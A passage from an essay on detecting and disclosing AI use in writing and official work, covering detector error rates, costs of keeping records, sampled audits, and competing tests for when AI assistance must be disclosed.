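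The better commercial detectors now produce far fewer false positives than that. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested the detector Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts that a journal had published before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged one. They also had 23 versions of language models rewrite older abstracts, and Pangram missed between 6.5 and 79.8 percent of the rewrites, depending on the model version.

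Nakajima and Mizuno also trained a separate detector for each of the 23 versions and flagged an abstract if any of them fired. This caught nearly all the rewrites, but it wrongly flagged 11.9 percent of human abstracts, because each detector added its own mistakes. Applied to the 10,000 papers, these rates give very different results:

| Detector | Wrong flags (of 8,000 human papers) | Correct flags (of 2,000 AI papers) | Share of flags that are wrong |
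|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 400 | 1,600 | 20% |
| Pangram, on the version it caught most often | About 2 | About 1,870 | 0.1% |
| Pangram, on the version it caught least often | About 2 | About 400 | 0.4% |
| 23 detectors together | About 950 | At least 1,970 | About a third |

A Pangram flag is therefore strong evidence, at least for prose like these abstracts, but the lack of a flag proves little. The false-flag rate could be higher elsewhere, because the abstracts came from a single journal and earlier research found that detectors flag non-native English writers more often. Results also go out of date quickly, and Pangram withdrew the tested version on 30 September 2026. One track of the NeurIPS 2026 conference has already acted on such flags, rejecting 178 submissions, 18.4 percent of the total, after screening with Pangram.

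Other tests also found that false flags are rare, though some were too small to establish how rare. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor a competitor, GPTZero, flagged any of 200 human texts. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be about 1.5 percent, which would mean 120 false flags among 8,000 human papers. The two detectors also gave conflicting results on 118 of 1,000 articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), though that study used an older version of Pangram.

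Partial AI use is harder to judge, and both detectors have a "mixed" label for it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-flag rate on college application essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when mixed labels and low-confidence verdicts counted as AI. An editor who counts them to catch light AI use will therefore wrongly accuse more people.

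Detectors also struggle to tell AI editing from AI drafting, as Zhu and colleagues note, although a policy may allow one and ban the other. Conferences that allow AI only for polishing peer reviews therefore can't currently enforce that rule, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026).

### Ideas and analysis

Detectors like Pangram check only a paper's wording. If researchers had used AI only for analysis in half of the 2,000 papers, even a perfect detector of AI text would miss those 1,000.

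Researchers have begun to build detectors for AI-generated ideas. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reduces each document to an outline of what it says, such as an account of an event followed by a judgement on it, and trains a model to tell the outlines of human documents from those of AI documents. In one test, 17 computer science students and faculty wrote 50 stories from AI-generated outlines without seeing the AI's own text. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, flagged 8 percent of these stories as AI, and IdeaLens flagged 68 percent. When a model wrote the prose from a full human outline, Pangram flagged 92 percent and IdeaLens 7 percent.

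This qualifies the common claim that software can't detect where ideas came from. But the writers followed a complete AI plan, which is a much stronger influence than a single suggested hypothesis, and the tool still missed about a third of their stories. IdeaLens recognises ideas that resemble a model's typical ones, so it may mistake a person's conventional ideas for a model's. It also can't detect an omission, since an outline lists only what the document contains. Rajendhran and colleagues say that its verdict on a newspaper opinion piece was a prediction, not direct evidence of how the author wrote it.

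### What it costs to keep everything

*Who Wrote This?* recommends preserving evidence such as drafts, notes and source records while people work, rather than reconstructing the process from style afterwards. Storage is seldom the obstacle. If 5,000 officials in a ministry each had 20 chatbot exchanges a day, averaging 2,000 words per exchange, they would produce 22 million exchanges in 220 working days. The text would take up about 260 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop, though uploaded files would add much more.

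At one minute per exchange, the ministry would need more than 200 full-time staff to review all of a year's logs. Unless it had some way to choose what to read, the logs would protect people only after somebody had noticed a problem.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem than storage. A prompt may contain a claimant's medical history, and each stored copy could be leaked or have to be handed over in a lawsuit. C2PA warns that prompts may include personal or sensitive data, and that software should have the author's consent before embedding them in a file. An organisation can reduce the risk by keeping a prompt inside its own systems and publishing only that it exists. The Texas court in *Tate* took a similar approach when it ordered an inventory of ChatGPT conversations rather than the conversations themselves.

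Detailed records also let employers watch their staff. *Humanly* logs when a writer leaves the workspace and comes back, which could show a manager how long the writer was away. In a small study of the platform, with 30 people in each role, those who inspected the records rated them 4.36 out of 5 on fairness and trust. The writers' average was 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety about being recorded, and some were uneasy. Officials who feel watched may also move to private accounts. Logging exchanges with the AI but not keystrokes or absences would keep most of the evidence about influence and intrude less on staff.

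### Auditing a sample

An organisation can keep its records private and have an outsider check a random sample, rather than publish every prompt. Suppose the imaginary ministry makes 5,000 AI-assisted decisions a year, and an auditor picks 60 at random. For each one, she reads the original documents and notes the important points before she looks at the AI's summary, so that the summary can't influence which points she notes. Then she checks what the summary left out and whether the omission mattered.

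If 5 percent of the summaries omit something important, the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad summary in a sample of 60, because the chance that all 60 are sound is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, she would need to check about 300 decisions for the same chance. Checking 60 decisions at four hours each would take 240 hours, a small fraction of the time needed to read every log. The ministry could publish the error rate without publishing anybody's prompts.

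The auditor should sample decisions, not logs, because a sample of logs would miss decisions made with an unrecorded chatbot. If a sampled decision has no log, she can ask the official how it was reached. The answer may be false, but she can still compare the decision with the sources. That comparison would reveal the analyst's eleven missing objectors, whichever tool omitted them.

Such an audit is better for measuring a tool's error rate than for deterring people from hiding their AI use, because with 60 audits among 5,000 decisions, each decision has only a 1.2 percent chance of selection. The ministry could sample the most consequential decisions more heavily, but would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

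Auditors also need the power to obtain records. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, inspect companies, order them to retain data and appoint independent auditors, but only for the systems it supervises directly. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain documentation through the authorities that police the market. An equality regulator that suspected the hospital's ranking of disadvantaging older pharmacists could use this route if it asked before the logs expired.

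## Which hidden uses of AI should be disclosed, and to whom?

Even with complete records of AI use, people would still have to decide which uses must be reported. Scholars and rule-makers have proposed five tests, which differ most on AI use that leaves nothing in the finished work.

### Five tests

The narrowest test for disclosure is whether the result contains AI-made material. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, lets authors create content with generative AI if they fully disclose it in the work. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 21 of 65 leading computer science conferences quote, mention or link to the ACM's policy. The EU's labelling duty for published text also depends on whether the text contains AI-made content. This test is easy to apply because an author can usually point to the paragraph or chart that the model made.

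Resnik and Hosseini instead set a threshold of substantial use, based on whether the use affected the work's substance. *When disclosure rules are not enough* summarises their scheme as making disclosure optional for editing, finding references, brainstorming and feedback on existing ideas, and unnecessary for incidental help such as a suggested phrase.

Marcin Mirończuk, who wrote that summary, makes a different distinction, which suggests asking whether AI did the part of the work that people trust the person to do. Mirończuk calls it "cognitive delegation" when a researcher uses a model's output as the basis for deciding which claims, sources, methods or interpretations should count. A model that collects candidate references does only routine work if the researcher assesses each source herself and, where completeness matters, adds a proper search. If she treats the model's list as the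 whole literature, she has delegated a judgement. Mirończuk wants researchers to apply this distinction to themselves and does not propose a new reporting duty. The draft global standard for research described earlier comes closer to one, since authors would report when they left to AI decisions that experts normally make.

Lawmakers have often based disclosure rules on whether a decision about someone relied on AI. The EU's AI Act and Canada's directive on automated decisions work roughly this way. The person concerned usually can't see how an employer or a ministry reached its decision, so the law requires the organisation to explain it.

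The broadest rule requires authors to disclose any use of AI. Bor Luen Tang, a biochemist in Singapore, defends it in *Undeclared AI-assisted academic writing as a form of research misconduct*, arguing that undeclared use misrepresents how the research came about and so amounts to falsification. Under Tang's rule, even an author who used AI only to polish her language should publish the prompts and her original draft. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, two large societies, the AAAI for AI researchers and the IEEE for engineers, also ask authors to disclose any use, but neither specifies which details to give.

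### The analyst's paper under each test

Suppose the ministry analyst, after relying on the AI summary and keeping an idea from one of the model's draft options, also had it correct the grammar of her finished paper. Whether she must disclose each use depends on the test:

| Test | Summary of responses | Draft options | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI material is in the result | No | No | Yes, read literally |
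| The use affected the substance | Yes | Arguable | No |
| AI did the part she is trusted for | Yes | Yes, if she considered no others | No |
| A decision about a person relied on it | No | No | No |
| Any use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule that covers only AI material in the finished work would, oddly, require a writer to disclose AI's corrections to her commas but not her use of an AI summary that left out an objection raised by eleven people.

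The test about decisions does not apply because her paper advises on general policy. If officials used the same summary to decide whether one clinic could keep its licence, the clinic's owner would have a strong claim to know about the use of AI.

Asking whether AI changed the substance of the work gives a sensible result for the summary, but the draft options fit two of Resnik and Hosseini's categories, because she both brainstormed with the model and took content from it. Taken by itself, the question is also hard for her to answer, because she doesn't know what the summary left out. She could honestly say that it changed nothing. Resnik and Hosseini partly avoid this problem by counting some kinds of use, such as analysing content, as substantial whatever their effect.

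When an official has a model summarize 200 consultation responses, it works best to ask whether the model did the part people trusted her to do, because she knows whether she read the responses. People who answer a consultation expect an official to read what they wrote, and she left that to the model. If she had read all 200 and used the summary as an index, the model would have done routine work. Computer scientists seem to reason similarly, since those Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought disclosure less necessary when a person had led the work and closely checked the output.

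People judge their own delegation to AI generously. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, explains how this can happen without dishonesty. An author who develops an argument with AI and later rewrites all the prose tends to remember the AI as temporary support. She may also conclude that her use was minor by comparing herself with someone who accepted every suggestion. Fang and colleagues found that when a writer let the AI take the lead, readers considered disclosure more necessary, while writers considered it less necessary. A disclosure form should therefore ask factual questions, such as "Which responses did you read yourself?", and leave the judgement about trust to whoever wrote the rule.

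### Whoever signs answers for it

The strongest objection to all five tests is that whoever signs the work is responsible for it, so the tool is irrelevant. If the analyst's advice is wrong, she and her minister are responsible, just as they would be if she had misread the responses herself. Loi describes a version of this objection in ethics research, which holds that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on whether its author found it alone, in conversation or by prompting a model, so readers should evaluate the argument and ignore its origin.

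The objection holds when readers can check the work from what they are given. They don't need to know whether a model suggested a step in a proof, or found a case that the lawyer then read and cited correctly. Loi replies that philosophers disagree about whether soundness is all that matters in ethics, since some think moral inquiry depends on the inquirer's own engagement. That may justify disclosure in a philosophy journal, though Loi concedes that not every ethical argument requires it. Loi's reply does little to help the eleven objectors, whose concern is that the paper lacks the evidence a reader would need to check it.

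Models may well produce such gaps regularly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries consistently under-represented minority views. A smaller model trained on people's ratings scored the summaries, and its scores correlated with human ones at only about 0.48. Newer summarisers may do better. But a summary that leans towards the majority still reads well, so neither the signer nor the reader has reason to doubt it.

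Asking a model to come up with its own objections would not fill the gap. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written feedback on proposed US regulations with real public comments. Procedural points made up 60 percent of the models' claims, compared with 16 percent of people's. Only 0.8 percent of the models' claims drew on experience.

The objection also fails when the signer doesn't know how the work was done and so can't check it. A minister who approves the policy assumes that an official read the responses. Judge Neals issued an opinion without knowing that an intern had used ChatGPT. Both were responsible, but neither could act responsibly until somebody told them about the AI. Mirończuk argues that responsibility for a claim is "substantive rather than merely nominal" only when the person has enough access to the reasons behind it. In large scientific collaborations, often nobody can answer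 for the whole paper, so Mirończuk asks contributors to be able to defend the claims in their own part. By that standard, the analyst can't answer for the sentence "We considered all responses", because she can't defend it.

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives accountability as a reason for disclosure. If a study is faulty, investigators need to know what the AI did before they can decide who made the mistake.

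Ordinary people don't seem to think the signature settles the matter either. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 Americans judged a researcher who delegated part of a study to either a PhD student or a language model. When the researcher used the model, they trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects and expected less accurate results. But they weren't told how the researcher checked the work, so a fuller disclosure might have reassured some of them.

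### Fatigue, enforcement and language

Requiring disclosure of every use of AI would produce far more notices than anybody would read. Suppose a ministry publishes 1,000 papers a year, its staff use AI on 900 of them, and for 30 of those an official relies on an AI summary instead of the sources. If all 900 carry the same notice, only one notice in 30 points to a serious risk, and readers will learn to skip them. Advice to disclose when in doubt has the same effect. The ACM tells uncertain authors to "err on the side of caution", but *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), a study of journal editors' expectations, finds that such advice sounds simple but is hard to apply. A rule limited to the trusted part of the work would produce only the 30 or so notices that are worth reading.

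A second complaint is that unenforceable rules burden only the honest. Hosseini and colleagues make this argument about writing help. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) borrows from the economics of adverse selection, in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones pay less for all of them, and honest sellers leave the market. It concludes that voluntary disclosure will not lead to a workable standard, and that no mandate will produce truthful disclosure as long as admitting AI use lowers people's opinion of the work. Bans make this worse, because a reviewer who used AI despite a ban can't disclose it without confessing to a violation, and a reviewer who didn't use it can't prove that.

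These are good reasons not to ask authors for a general admission of AI use, but they are weaker against a specific question that everyone must answer. The statement "I read all 200 responses" is either true or false, and an employer that logs which files its staff open can sometimes check it. Because everyone must answer, honest people also don't have to volunteer the information. The paper on adverse selection similarly proposes that authors report AI use by task, separating literature review, data analysis, code and drafting, and that reviewers file a graded statement of their own.

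Harm to people writing in a second language is the most serious of the three complaints. Matsubara points out that these authors can be harmed whether or not they use AI, because a journal may also wonder why researchers with important data and awkward English didn't use it. Hosseini and colleagues would replace written statements about language help with a voluntary checkbox, which nobody could see until after publication. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* calls for authors to tell editors about every use. For ordinary polishing, Hosseini and colleagues have the better case, because editors can reject a paper and have little use for the information.

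Translation is a harder case because a researcher who has a model translate her article into a language she reads poorly needs help checking the text she signs. The computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey rated disclosure as more necessary for translating a paper than for drafting parts of one. A journal could reasonably ask about translation after accepting the article, then have a fluent colleague compare the two versions. The author would get help without risking rejection for disclosing.

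### Choosing the recipient

A rule can require detailed disclosure without making any of it public. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* would let readers request the full account that authors give to editors. Courts already distinguish between recipients, as when the judge in *Tate* read a litigant's chats privately.

Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, a New York firm, have proposed a rule for disclosure inside companies. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues (2026), in *Why Companies Should Consider Requiring Internal Disclosure of AI Use*, observe that many organisations make employees check AI output but let them circulate it without mentioning the AI. Under the rule in the firm's chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, employees would mark the AI-generated parts of their work before sharing it inside or outside the company.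 The rule would apply when AI generated a material portion of the work, somebody is going to rely on the work in a decision, and a mistake or omission could affect that decision.

The firm's best argument is that the notice tells a manager how closely to review a document. She may reasonably defer to a trusted colleague who spent hours researching it, but she should defer less when a model wrote it and may have left out a limitation or invented an exception. The firm also hopes that routine disclosure will make AI use seem normal, which might reduce the loss of trust that experiments have found.

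Debevoise's rule would cover the model's summary if the analyst forwarded it to a colleague. It would probably not cover her own paper, because no portion of that is AI-generated, even though failing to disclose the AI use could easily affect the minister's decision. Dropping the requirement that some of the work be AI-generated would fix this. Employees would then disclose AI use whenever a decision will rely on work that used AI output in place of sources nobody read.

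Disclosure to clients raises separate questions of contract and confidentiality. Morgan Lewis' *AI Usage Policies Revisited* (2025) reports that some companies require employees to tell a supervisor when they use AI, and that these companies decide case by case whether to tell anyone outside. Firms need consent from some clients before including AI-generated content in work for them.

Universities face the same choice. Emory University's *When & How to Disclose AI Use* says that staff don't always need to disclose AI use publicly if a human has reviewed and approved the final version. But it still calls for written disclosure when AI made a substantive contribution, such as generating core ideas, summarising major sections of text or conducting an analysis. The two provisions are compatible if review is meant to catch errors in the wording and disclosure is meant to reveal AI's influence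 on the content. This division seems sensible, because a reviewer who reads only the final version can't find what an AI summary left out. Emory's rule on summaries would probably cover the analyst, but its suggested notice names the tool and the content it helped to generate, so it would need rewording for a paper with no generated text.

Emory asks only for "discretion" in internal communications, whereas Debevoise thinks internal readers especially need to know about AI use. For the consultation, Debevoise is right, because the minister will act on the paper and can ask someone to read the responses. A one-sentence disclosure would be enough, such as "I worked from an AI summary and did not read the individual responses." An auditor needs to see the responses, the prompts and the summary, and can keep them confidential.

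The respondents should hear about it too, because each knows what they wrote. The ministry could send them the summary, say that an official had relied on it, and invite corrections before the minister decides. Releasing the summary would do little to discourage frank advice, because it describes the public's views rather than the analyst's. With a tool like Consult, the ministry could also tell people which theme their response was filed under, so the eleven objectors could check whether their point had been kept.
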